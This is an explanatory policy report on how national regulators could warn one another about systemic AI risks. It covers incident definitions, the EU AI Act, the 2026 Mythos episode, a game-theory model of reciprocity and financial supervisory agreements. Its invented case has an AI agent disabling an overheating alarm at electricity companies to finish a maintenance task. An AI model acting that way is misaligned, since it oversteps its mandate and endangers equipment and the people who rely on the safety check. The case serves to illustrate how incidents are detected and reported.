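# How national regulators could warn one another about systemic AI risks

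## What it means for regulators to warn one another

A regulator is a public authority with legal power to supervise an activity such as banking, medicine, aviation, power generation or, more recently, artificial intelligence. Its powers usually end at the national border, but the dangers it watches for often cross it. A large bank owes money in dozens of countries, and a developer can offer one AI model to users in most of the world on the same day. Regulators have therefore set up ways to warn their foreign counterparts about dangers that have appeared at home. These arrangements have been used for years or decades in finance, public health, nuclear safety, cybersecurity and aviation. As of late 2026, those for AI are new or exist only as proposals.

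An early warning is information that arrives while the recipient can still prevent or limit harm. A warning network is a standing arrangement among authorities in several countries to send one another such warnings. Each country's contact point is the office that sends and receives them.

One such warning passed from the US to Britain in December 2026. AI companies had told the US government about discoveries that weaken some of the encryption now in use, and on 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned the public without giving details. The next day, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new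 and valid, and said he saw no immediate threat. He would not name the algorithms, and referred questions about who had made the discovery to the NSA. The NCSC urged British organisations to move to newer encryption on the timetable it had already set. A government with no classified link to Washington had only the public warning, which did not identify the weakened encryption.

The NCSC mostly advises; it does not license or fine AI developers. The office that first hears of a danger often lacks the power to act on it, so a warning may have to pass from that office to one with the power to act in the same country before it goes abroad.

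### Incidents, hazards and near misses

Two authorities can only exchange warnings easily if they mean the same thing by the words. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has drafted definitions for this purpose. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, define an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. Four kinds of harm count:

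- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance of the same sort that "could plausibly lead to" one of those harms. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Perset and Aranda use "near miss" more broadly, for any event that could have led to an AI incident, and count all near misses as hazards.

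Suppose a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose of a drug. If a patient takes it and dies, that is an incident. If a pharmacist refuses to fill the prescription, it is a near miss. If the developer's testers find the error before any user has asked about that drug, it is a hazard that has not yet led to a near miss. All three are worth warning regulators abroad about, because the same chatbot may be answering patients in their countries and an early warning could prevent harm there.

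Perset and Aranda also grade incidents. A serious incident involves a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious violation of rights, or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. A disaster disrupts a whole community and may exceed its capacity to cope. Perset and Aranda leave each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* says the definitions are meant to give regulators a common point of reference, but also promises them flexibility over which incidents and hazards to address. These aims are in tension, because two regulators can adopt identical wording and still disagree about whether an event warrants a warning.

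A standing condition is a continuing harm, spread over many people, with no single event to report. An example is a hiring model, used by thousands of employers, that marks down one group of applicants slightly. The word "circumstance" in the OECD definition leaves room for such harms, and Perset and Aranda note that small incidents can add up to a serious one. But a reporting form that begins with the time and place of the event would still miss them.

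### Two meanings of systemic risk

Broadly, systemic risk is the risk of harm that spreads through a whole system, such as banking, or widely through society. Finance and EU law each define the term more narrowly, and their definitions overlap less than one might expect.

The financial meaning of "systemic risk" took its present shape after the crisis that began in 2007. The G20 governments asked for guidance from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, joined the work. The IMF, BIS and FSB's *Guidance to Assess the Systemic Importance of Financial Institutions, Markets and Instruments* (2009) defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to financial services that is caused by an impairment of all or part of the financial system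 and could have serious negative consequences for the real economy. A fall in share prices meets this definition if it weakens banks so much that they stop lending, but not if it only makes households poorer.

Financial trouble usually becomes systemic through contagion. When a bank cannot pay its debts, its creditors run short of cash, depositors elsewhere begin to doubt their own banks, and sound firms lose access to credit. The IMF, BIS and FSB therefore judge an institution's systemic importance by its size, how easily others could take over its services, and its links to the rest of the system.

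Article 3(65) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's online text *Article 3*, sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. And it must be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that other firms build on it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic).

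Suppose a mid-sized bank leaves its cash management to an old and modest AI model. The model makes an error, the bank misses its payments to other banks that evening, those banks miss theirs, and within days ordinary firms cannot borrow. This is systemic risk in the financial sense, but probably not under Article 3(65), because it does not depend on the most advanced models.

A new frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) might be the first that can give a novice working help with a biological weapon. The Act's definition is aimed at dangers like this one, which don't require a bank to fail or damage to spread through a chain of institutions.

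Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, think the Act defines systemic risk wrongly. They consider three readings of the word "specific" and reluctantly conclude that a risk counts only if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in lesser ones. They point out that research on finance locates systemic risk in the interactions between components, while the Act locates it in the properties of a single component. They also note that a model can drop out of the definition when a stronger one appears, even though its own dangers and its users have not changed. This objection is particularly important for a warning network. Legislators may have good reasons to put heavy duties only on the largest developers, as Hacker and colleagues accept, but a foreign regulator wants to hear about a dangerous model whether or not it is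 among the most advanced. The definition's reference to the Union market is also of little use to a regulator in Brazil or Japan.

### Five arrangements for passing a warning

A memorandum of understanding records how authorities intend to help one another. The one among members of IOSCO (2012), the worldwide organisation of securities regulators, creates no legally binding obligations. The summary in the FSB's *IOSCO Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding* (2012) lists the memorandum's main subjects, including how to handle a foreign request for assistance and how the recipient may use the information.

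A standing group of supervisors brings together the authorities that share responsibility for one firm or field. In banking, BIS guidance describes "supervisory colleges", which are working groups of the supervisors who oversee a single international banking group. Under the current guidance, colleges are generally not decision-making bodies, so each member acts under its own law.

Under treaty notification, states have a notification duty, a legal obligation to tell other states or an international body about an event. The treaty also sets the trigger, the condition that requires or permits a warning. For example, the 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents sets a trigger.

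An alert platform is a shared electronic system where authorised offices post alerts that the other members can read immediately. European food authorities use one to report contaminated products, so a country can pull a batch from its shops soon after a neighbour finds the problem.

A government hotline is a direct line between two governments, reserved for emergencies in which a misunderstanding could itself do damage. Washington and Moscow set up the best-known one in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis.

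Governments can combine a treaty that creates the duty to warn, a platform that carries the message, and a memorandum that settles who may read it. The link between the NSA and the NCSC fits none of these descriptions well. It grew out of an intelligence partnership that most countries have no prospect of joining.

### One warning, stage by stage

An invented case shows how many things have to go right for one regulator to warn another. A developer in Country A sells electricity companies an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself. The companies use it to maintain their control software. An engineer asks the agent to clear a list of faults. An overheating alarm keeps interrupting the job, and the agent switches the alarm off. A technician notices and turns it back on before any equipment burns. Electricity companies in Country B use the same agent.

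The first stage is detection, which requires somebody to recognise the event as an AI problem. The technician may well log it as a faulty alarm, and the agent may have recorded the change as routine maintenance. Only the developer can compare many customers, so if the electricity company tells nobody, nobody sees a pattern.

The next step is a report to the national authority. Suppose Country A's law requires reports of "serious incidents" and copies the definition in the European Commission's text of the AI Act, which covers malfunctions that lead to death, serious harm or serious disruption. The incident caused none of these, so nobody has to report it. The developer may also stay silent for fear of bad publicity, or the electricity company may tell the energy regulator but not the AI authority.

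Officials must then assess whether the report is true, how bad the next occurrence could be and who else is exposed. For that they need the logs, engineers who can reproduce the fault, and the developer's customer list. They can err by waiting so long for certainty that a transformer catches fire in Country B before they send a warning, or by passing on every odd report until their colleagues abroad stop reading them.

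Then Country A's contact point has to send the warning abroad. Secrecy laws that protect the developer's business information may forbid this, or lawyers may cut so much from the message that Country B cannot tell which product it concerns. The contact list may also be out of date. The sender will often attach a use limit, a rule on what the recipient may do with the information and whom it may tell. If the limit is too strict, officials in Country B will know about the danger but be unable to warn their own electricity companies.

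Country B's authority is responsible for acting on the warning. The sensible step is to have the companies cut off the agent's access to alarms until the developer has a fix. But the authority may not know which companies use the agent, may have no power over a foreign developer, or may doubt a warning it cannot check. It can also overreact. If it bans the product that afternoon and names the developer on television, Country A will be more hesitant to send the next warning.

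The last step is feedback. Country B replies that it has found two more companies where the agent had switched alarms off. The first incident now looks like part of a pattern, so Country A can press the developer for a repair and later send an all-clear. Without a reply, Country A never learns whether its warning was right, and Country B's emergency restrictions may stay in place for months after the fault is fixed.

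Disaster planners divide the work in a similar way. *Early warning system* (2017), a definition from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, lists four elements: knowledge of the risk, detection and forecasting, communication by an official source, and preparedness to respond. It adds a feedback mechanism and cautions that a failure in one component could make the whole system fail.

A network in which every office does fairly well can still lose four warnings in ten. Suppose each of the five stages from detection to action works nine times in ten, independently of the others. The chance that a detectable danger leads to action abroad is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 59 per cent. Perfecting any one stage raises that chance only to 0.9<sup>4</sup>, or about 66 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real failures tend to cluster, since a country with no engineers to assess a report may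 also lack a working contact point.

### Public databases and domestic reporting laws

A warning network sends particular information to particular offices, often in confidence, whereas a public incident database collects events for anyone to study. The OECD runs such a database for AI. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, it draws on a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events daily into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD gives the number of incidents and hazards found each day as around 10 in one place and 30 in another.

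The monitor processes events that are one to four days old, and the OECD does not independently verify the news reports. This is good enough for counting events and spotting trends, but the switched-off alarm would enter the database only if a journalist heard about it, and by then Country B could have seen the same news report. The OECD also plans to accept direct submissions, in line with the 29 criteria in its *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*. These submissions may include events that never reach the press.

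A domestic reporting law, by contrast, obliges companies to tell their own government. *AI incident reporting*, Shaffer Shane's paper for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British non-profit, argues for such a regime in the UK. He wanted the government to learn about new kinds of AI harm through established reporting processes rather than the news. The reports would let officials see how AI fails in use, coordinate the response to major incidents and pick up early signs of larger harms.

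All of that helps with the first three stages of a warning, and a network has little to send without it. But such a law may not address warnings to other countries. If it covered near misses, the authority in Country A would learn about the alarm, but the legislature would have to write separate provisions on whether the authority must, or even may, tell Country B.

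## Why a regulator would share a warning, and why it might not

Suppose the law in Country A allows its AI authority to tell Country B about the switched-off alarm but does not require it to. The head of the authority would have to explain to a minister why a foreign government should hear bad news about a domestic company. The usual case for sharing has five premises:

1. The danger crosses borders.
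2. One country learns of it first.
3. Other countries can act on the news.
4. They would not learn of it in time by other means.
5. Sharing the news costs less than it saves.

A good test of these premises began in April 2026, when the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic feared the model could lead to large-scale cyberattacks, so it gave access only to selected organisations. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that these were 12 US technology companies and another 40 organisations that Anthropic did not name. Most other governments had to gather what information they could on their own.

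### Testing the premises

Mythos mattered well beyond the US, because banks everywhere run old software with undiscovered flaws. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and chair of the FSB, called it "a very serious challenge for all of us", as The Irish Times reported in *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). Many AI failures are more local. A model built around one country's welfare rules can do great harm there and none abroad. An official therefore has to ask whether other countries use the same model, or software open to the same attack. For large general-purpose models, the answer is nearly always yes. Regulators elsewhere may still learn from a local failure. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, ranks information sharing as its second most important priority and says that organisations now learn about attack patterns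 and failures in isolation.

The government of the country that hosts a developer usually learns of a risk first. US agencies called in the heads of the most important banks to warn them about Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic*. The news outlet Politico asked eight European cybersecurity agencies, and only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic, though it had not been able to test the model. Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, relays a report by the news site Axios that the NSA's oversight of unreleased models works like "a secret regulatory regime". Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos reached everyone at once, but most governments learned from it only that the model could find flaws. To repair them, a bank needs to know what the flaws are and whose software they are in.

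Officials can often usefully act on even a vague warning. About a week after the announcement, European Central Bank supervisors were preparing to ask banks how ready they were, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). Gizmodo's *European Cyber Agencies Feel Left Out of Anthropic's Spooky AI Party* reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had direct access to Mythos, and that the minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that Britain had acted on the institute's findings. A country with few security engineers could do much less with the same findings.

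A good warning can spare a government an unnecessary emergency, even if it doesn't seem to change the government's plans. After its classified briefing on encryption, the NCSC kept its old timetable, which, as Martin notes, gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030. But the briefing helped it to reassure the public with some authority. EU officials had to calm the public with little reliable information, according to *Европа опасается новых угроз кибербезопасности из-за недостатка информации из США* (2026), a summary of a Politico story by the Azerbaijani news site Зеркало.az.

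The premise most open to doubt is that other countries would not find out in time without a warning. A foreign regulator can ask the developer. EU officials met Anthropic on 15 April, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. In May the European Commission was talking to OpenAI about access to its rival model, according to LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Regulators can also pool what they know. The FSB began collecting its members' information about Mythos in April, according to Claims Journal's *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bailey later asked Anthropic to brief finance ministries and central banks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is briefing the Financial Stability Board*.

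But asking the developer was slow and depended on its goodwill. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) dates the first access for an EU body, the cybersecurity agency ENISA, to the start of June, nearly two months after the announcement. EU law gave officials little leverage before the model's release, because some of the law's obligations begin only when a model reaches the market.

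The host government can also close this route. Soon after ENISA's agreement, the US Department of Commerce sent Anthropic an export control directive. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Anthropic said the order required it to suspend all access by non-US nationals to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the version promised to ENISA. The reason is disputed. According to IAPP's *The Anthropic episode*, US officials saw a serious way around Fable 5's safeguards, while Anthropic considered the problem narrow. Either way, an agency that relied only on the developer risked suddenly losing its source.

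A country also can't count on its own reporting rules to reveal the danger. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that some countries depend on rules written for other kinds of incidents, such as data breaches or service outages. A severe AI incident that involves neither may not trigger a report.

A regulator also has reasons not to share a warning. It can embarrass the regulator that missed the problem and the company that caused it. Foreign governments may overreact, as some did when they imposed travel bans after early disease reports. Details of a flaw may leak to people who want to exploit it. The host may also lose an advantage. CEPA's *Europe Should Blame Itself for Its Mythos Exclusion* argues that Washington no longer fully trusts its European allies and increasingly treats advanced AI as a strategic asset. A request for safety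 information can also look like a request for a commercial benefit. Joachim Nagel, president of Germany's central bank, wanted all relevant institutions to have Mythos both to prevent misuse and to avoid "competitive distortions", according to Bloomberg's *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says* (2026).

A sender can reduce these drawbacks by sharing its advice without the secret behind it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reported that in December the NSA published guidance telling operators of sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods. Any government could copy that advice without knowing what the AI companies had discovered. But leaving out details makes a warning less useful. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel told Politico that he expected Europe to receive the most important information late.

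Since one warning can protect dozens of countries, its total benefit will often outweigh the burden of sharing it. But the recipients get most of the benefit, while the sender bears much of the burden. Even if all five premises are true, the country that holds the information may have no selfish reason to share it.

### Warnings as a repeated game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when self-interest is enough to make a regulator share a warning. In a simple example with invented numbers, two countries face a long series of dangers, one per round. In each round, one country learns of the danger first and decides whether to warn the other. If it does, it loses 3 units, for embarrassment and the risk of leaks, and the other country gains 10.

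In a single round, a selfish country would stay silent and save 3. Over many rounds, each country can punish the other for staying silent. Suppose each country shares until the other stays silent, and then never shares again.

If each country is equally likely to learn first, it receives a warning in half the rounds and sends one in the other half. Its average gain per round is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 3 = 3.5.

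Now suppose one country has just learned of a danger. Silence saves it 3 today but costs it an average of 3.5 in every later round. The weight of that loss depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit received in the next round. The expected gain from the next round is worth 3.5δ today, the one after that 3.5δ<sup>2</sup>, and so on. The whole series adds up to 3.5δ/(1 − δ), so sharing pays when:

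3.5δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 3

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3.5δ ≥ 3 − 3δ. Adding 3δ to both sides gives 6.5δ ≥ 3, so δ must be at least 3/6.5, or about 0.46.

A government that values next year's benefits at 90 per cent of this year's easily passes this test if a danger appears every year. If dangers appear eight years apart, δ is 0.9<sup>8</sup>, or about 0.43, and reciprocity fails. Countries that frequently exchange small warnings therefore have more to lose by staying silent than countries that wait for a catastrophe before sharing any.

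The calculation also assumes that each country notices when the other withholds a warning. In practice, a country may never learn that the other knew of the risk. If countries detect only one in four withheld warnings, the expected punishment falls to a quarter of its size and δ must be at least 0.77.

### When one country usually learns first

If the costs and benefits stay the same but Country A learns first 90 per cent of the time, it receives a warning in only one round out of ten and sends one in the other nine. Its average gain per round is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7. Country A is better off without the arrangement, so Country B cannot induce it to share by threatening to end the arrangement. Patience doesn't help, because a patient country gives more weight to its future losses.

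| How often A learns first | A's average gain per round | B's average gain per round | Total | Lowest δ at which A shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 0.46 |
| 70% | 0.9 | 6.1 | 7 | 0.77 |
| 90% | −1.7 | 8.7 | 7 | none |

The sender still loses 3 and the receiver still gains 10 from each warning, so the total is the same in every row and only its division changes. Country A stops gaining from the exchange once it learns first in more than 10/13 of the rounds, or about 77 per cent.

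The US hosts most of the leading frontier developers, so it is probably close to the bottom row for discoveries made inside their laboratories. Other countries would have few such discoveries to offer in return. On this model, a promise to share with whoever shares back would give the US no reason to warn them, even if a warning would help them far more than it would hurt the US.

Accidents in everyday use, by contrast, can happen wherever people use the model. A fault in an AI agent may show up first at an electricity company in Brazil, and the US would want to hear about it. Suppose all dangers are either laboratory discoveries or accidents in use, the two are equally common, and the US is first to learn of 90 per cent of the discoveries and 30 per cent of the accidents. It is then first to learn of 60 per cent of all dangers and gains 2.2 per round from sharing everything. A network that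 covers both kinds of danger therefore has a better chance of keeping the host interested. The host would do better still by exchanging accident reports and keeping laboratory discoveries to itself. Its partners would have to refuse that offer, which is hard because even the limited exchange would leave them slightly better off than no exchange.

The model also assumes that the sender is indifferent to the recipient's gain. A sender may welcome an ally's gain but count a rival's as a loss, which is a problem for any US–China channel.

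### What scholars of regulatory networks argue

Long before frontier AI, scholars were debating whether regulators could cooperate without a treaty. Anne-Marie Slaughter (1997), an American scholar of international law, argued that the state was not disappearing but separating into courts, agencies and legislatures that deal directly with their counterparts abroad. In *A New World Order* (2004), she explained that such networks could be effective because they are fast and flexible and can work across jurisdictions without a central authority. Members can only persuade one another, but an official, once persuaded, can use the full legal powers of a national agency at home.

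Slaughter draws on Kal Raustiala's study of regulators in securities, competition and environmental policy. Raustiala found that networks spread rules from stronger regulators to weaker ones, help weak states build the capacity to meet their obligations, and allow some cooperation that would not otherwise happen. He also pointed to network effects, the economic idea that a network becomes more valuable to each member as others join.

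Slaughter observes that US agencies spent years training foreign regulators who knew far less than they did. She explains that the agencies acted out of self-interest, because competent foreign agencies with compatible rules extend the reach of American regulators and make their jobs easier. By the same reasoning, a country that hosts AI developers and has most of the information might share warnings because it will need foreign help to trace an attack or to switch off a dangerous system abroad.

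Slaughter conceded that she could not systematically support her claims about the impact of networks, so she generalised from clusters of examples. Pierre-Hugues Verdier, a law professor, used case studies and reached a gloomier conclusion. His article *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* notes that regulators built informal networks in fields where no international treaty existed. In his summary of the article for the law blog Opinio Juris (2009), he argues that national regulators answer to domestic interests, so they can't simply pursue what is best for the world. They also lack the authority to trade a concession in one field for a benefit in another. When their interests conflict, he argues, they tend to weaken the common standard or accept the one that powerful states prefer, and the network then has little means of stopping members who break the standard.

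Verdier found that networks of regulators did fairly well where states wanted the same thing. Regulators in developed markets worked together against securities fraud, and competition authorities reduced delays in reviewing international mergers. The Basel Committee, a network of bank supervisors, had a more mixed record. Its rules at first raised the capital banks held against losses, but banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to apply the rules more loosely. Offshore financial centres were reluctant to help foreign investigators because lax and secretive regulation helped attract their customers.

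*Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), by a defender of networks on the same blog, objects that Verdier holds networks to too high a standard. Treaties and international courts also fail, and helping countries coordinate is worth something even if a network can do nothing else. But the reply concedes that networks "do not work when we would most like them to work". The Basel Committee and IOSCO did little in the financial crisis then under way, and the G20 governments led the international response.

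Verdier's account closely matches the game. When two countries are equally likely to learn of a risk first, both gain from sharing and networks should do well. But if one country nearly always learns first, sharing makes it worse off, and a network of specialists has little to offer it in return. His evidence is mostly about common standards and enforcement, though, which can impose lasting costs on a country's own firms. A warning is a smaller favour, so networks may be better at passing warnings than their record on bank capital suggests.

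### What could replace reciprocity

In the 90 per cent case, Country A starts to gain from sharing only if the net cost of each warning falls from 3 to about 1.1, or if it gets something else in return.

A regulator can lose less by sending a warning if the warning also prevents harm from spilling over into its own country. If attackers empty a European bank, for example, American banks that lent to it lose money too. If each warning prevents 2 units of spillover harm to Country A, its net loss per warning is 1, and its average gain per round is 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1. That is just enough to justify warning if the government is very patient, with a δ of at least 0.91. If each warning prevents more than 3 units of harm to Country A, it should warn even a country that never sends anything back. This motive is strong for bank failures and engineered diseases, but much weaker for a hiring model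 that treats applicants in another country unfairly.

Country B can also offer side benefits. With a δ of 0.9, a benefit worth a little over 2 units per round would keep Country A sharing and leave Country B with more than 6 of its 8.7. Britain, for example, could offer expertise. Anthropic says that the AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch. Other countries could offer investigators, incident data or access to their markets. But Verdier's point about authority applies here, because an AI regulator can promise to share test results, but only a minister or a head of government can offer benefits in trade or defence.

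Concern for its reputation can lead a regulator to share a warning without an explicit bargain. Slaughter proposed that networks set clear conditions for membership and make members' reputations matter, so that a regulator known for hiding problems would lose standing among colleagues whose help it needs. But colleagues will seldom learn that a regulator hid a problem if the information is classified, and an agency like the NSA may care little about its standing among civilian AI regulators.

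If regulators had a legal duty to warn one another, those who stayed silent would be breaking the law. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that some disclosure must be compulsory, because voluntary schemes are unlikely to get AI developers to reveal near misses that could hurt their reputations. Governments have similar reasons to hide their failures. A duty can also make it easier to be honest, because officials who must report don't have to justify doing so, and a routine report is less embarrassing.

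But a state normally has to consent to a treaty, and one that expects to lose 1.7 per round has little reason to sign. Countries could agree more easily before they knew which of them would send most of the warnings. With frontier AI, they already have a good idea who that will be, so the host would probably want side benefits in the same agreement. The duty would also need a penalty. If half of all withheld warnings were discovered, the penalty would have to exceed 6 to outweigh the 3 the host saves by saying nothing. Few countries could impose that on the US, though a group of them might by withholding information or help the US wants.

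## Permission to share: agreements between financial supervisors

A regulator may break the law by warning a foreign colleague about a risk, even when the warning is justified. Financial supervisors can require a bank to hand over its records, and the law usually obliges them to keep what they find secret. In Britain, under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, an official who discloses a firm's confidential information without legal authority can go to prison. These rules are useful because firms are more candid with officials who can't pass on their secrets, customers expect privacy, and news that a supervisor is worried about a bank can start a run on it.

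Secrecy laws usually contain exceptions, known as gateways, that let a supervisor give certain information to certain authorities for certain purposes. But a gateway may not cover the foreign authority that needs the information, or it may cover criminal investigations and not warnings. Some countries also have blocking laws, which forbid people to send particular records abroad. Supervisors can't remove these obstacles by agreement, because that usually takes a change in the law.

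### An entrance exam for securities regulators

Securities regulators police markets in shares and derivatives, where a fraudster may live in one country, trade through a broker in another and keep the proceeds in a third. IOSCO's *Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2002) is a single agreement under which they help with one another's investigations. Without it, the 130 regulators that had signed by the end of 2024 would need 8,385 separate agreements to connect every pair.

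The memorandum doesn't override secrecy laws. Instead, a regulator may sign only after showing that its country's laws already let it share. The applicant fills in a questionnaire and attaches the relevant statutes. It, or another public body in its country, must be able to obtain three kinds of evidence, and it must be able to pass them to a foreign regulator:

- records complete enough to reconstruct a trade, including the money that moved through bank and brokerage accounts;
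- the identity of the account holder, and of the people who own or control any local company involved;
- statements from people with relevant information, under compulsion if necessary.

It must be able to help even if it has no interest of its own in the case. It also has to list any secrecy or blocking laws that could hinder that help, and explain how it would protect information from abroad.

A team of officials from other member regulators checks the answers against the statutes. A screening group then makes a recommendation, and a committee of IOSCO chairmen decides. A regulator that falls short learns which provisions it can't meet. It can commit to seeking the missing powers and apply again once it has them.

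In this way, a document with no legal force can lead to changes in national law. IOSCO also decided to put pressure on non-signatories by barring them from nominating candidates for its leadership and suspending their votes and their places on its policy committees (Flanagan, 2013). According to IOSCO, only seven of its ordinary members had not signed by the end of 2024, and six of those had formally promised to seek the laws they lacked.

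The exam covers a regulator's legal powers but not its competence, so a regulator with excellent statutes and very few investigators could pass. If a signatory later stops cooperating, the others can give it time to improve, publicise its failure, suspend it or expel it.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose Brazil's securities regulator notices that somebody bought a large number of a company's shares through a broker in Singapore the day before a takeover. It writes to the contact office of Singapore's regulator, describing the facts, the records it wants and the law the buyer may have broken. Singapore's regulator then gets the records from the broker. The regulator can't refuse the request merely because the trade would have been legal in Singapore. The same rule would be useful for AI, where national laws also differ.

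The Brazilian regulator may use the records for the investigation it described and for closely related purposes, including public enforcement proceedings and help with a criminal prosecution. It needs Singapore's consent for any other use. If a court orders it to hand over the records, it must tell Singapore before complying and claim any legal exemption that might protect the records.

Singapore can refuse the request if helping would break its own law, if it has already begun a prosecution over the same facts or punished the same people, or if the request doesn't follow the memorandum. It can also refuse on grounds of "public interest or essential national interest". The memorandum doesn't define these terms, so a government could stretch them to cover almost any secret about frontier AI. It would still have to give its reasons, so the other side would at least know there was something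 to ask about.

IOSCO's *Enhanced Multilateral Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Consultation and Cooperation* (2016) covers more kinds of evidence, such as auditors' working papers. Signatories with the full set of powers can also obtain telephone and internet subscriber records. A regulator must acknowledge a request, or answer a query about its progress, within seven working days. But few countries have signed. Securities Commission Malaysia's *SC Signs IOSCO’s Enhanced Multilateral MOU for Greater Cross-Border Assistance* reports that Malaysia, Kenya and Spain joined 27 existing signatories, bringing the total to 30.

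The original memorandum remains much more popular, with 131 signatories according to IOSCO's work programme for 2026. Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Concludes 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) names Belize as the latest to sign. IOSCO, which counts exchanges of information rather than requests, recorded 526 in 2006 and 6,359 in 2024. The 2024 figure is about one a week for each signatory. Regulators evidently find the arrangement useful, but these figures don't measure how many exchanges came in time to prevent harm.

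### Requests and unprompted warnings

A regulator can only ask about a problem it already suspects. In the invented case of the switched-off alarm, officials in Country B had no reason to send Country A a request, because they had never heard of the fault.

Under both IOSCO memoranda, each signatory undertakes to make "all reasonable efforts" to volunteer information that could help another enforce its laws. But the 2002 memorandum's rules on permitted use apply only to information sent in response to a request. A regulator that received an unprompted tip had to keep it confidential, and could not tell from the text how else it might use it. The 2016 memorandum allows the recipient to use such information to investigate, secure compliance or enforce the law. Volunteering information still doesn't seem to be routine, since IOSCO was preparing a paper on how to do it well as late as 2024.

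The memoranda are also about enforcement, whereas a warning often concerns something that no law forbids. A developer that discovers its new model can help a novice make a biological weapon may not have broken any rule. Securities regulators have met a milder version of this problem with crypto-assets. IOSCO (2025) reviewed how countries were regulating them and found that authorities shared relatively little information across borders. It urged them to cooperate on more than enforcement. Some securities regulators have signed separate memoranda for everyday supervision. An AI agreement would likewise need to let officials share information to prevent harm, even when they don't suspect an offence.

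Privacy law can also be an obstacle. European financial authorities need safeguards before they can send personal data to most countries outside the European Economic Area. A separate arrangement from 2019 provides these safeguards, and 63 IOSCO members had signed it by the end of 2024. AI authorities would face the same problem when sending incident logs to foreign counterparts, because logs often contain users' conversations.

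Secrecy matters less when a regulator wants its warning to be public. For example, IOSCO built an alert network called I-SCAN as an early warning system against online investment fraud, and regulators can use it to publicise suspicious firms. They could not use it for confidential warnings, such as that a large bank was short of cash.

### From the Basel Concordat to BCCI

Bank supervisors watch the same bank for years, so they need ongoing cooperation rather than one-off requests. Their cooperation began after Bankhaus Herstatt, a West German bank, collapsed in 1974, causing losses and alarm in other countries. At the end of that year, central bank governors from the Group of Ten, an association of rich countries, set up the Basel Committee.

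In 1975 the Basel Committee issued the Concordat, which divided responsibility for a bank's foreign offices between two supervisors. The home supervisor is the authority in the parent bank's country, and now oversees the whole group. A host supervisor oversees the group's operations in another country. According to the committee's history, one aim was that no banking establishment should escape supervision.

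The division soon proved incomplete. When Italy's Banco Ambrosiano failed in 1982, the Italian authorities protected Italian depositors by moving its domestic business to a new bank. They disclaimed responsibility for Ambrosiano's Luxembourg subsidiary, according to a UN analysis reported in SUNS (1992), a news bulletin on trade and development. The committee revised the Concordat in 1983 to put more weight on exchanging information quickly, but bank secrecy laws in host countries still impeded this.

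The Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI) exposed a worse gap. It was based in Luxembourg but operated worldwide, and the Luxembourg authorities could not supervise the whole group. So in 1988 supervisors from Luxembourg, Britain, Spain and Switzerland formed a college to coordinate their work, and others, including Hong Kong, joined later. Each member could see part of the bank, but none had effective control over the whole group.

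Regulators closed BCCI in July 1991 after investigators found massive fraud. Leighton's *Rounding up the black sheep* puts the bank's debts to creditors at more than £10 billion. BCCI's liquidator later sued the Bank of England for letting BCCI operate despite what it allegedly knew, but dropped the case in 2005. A lawsuit like that gives supervisors an incentive to avoid hearing warnings, because they are easier to blame if they received one.

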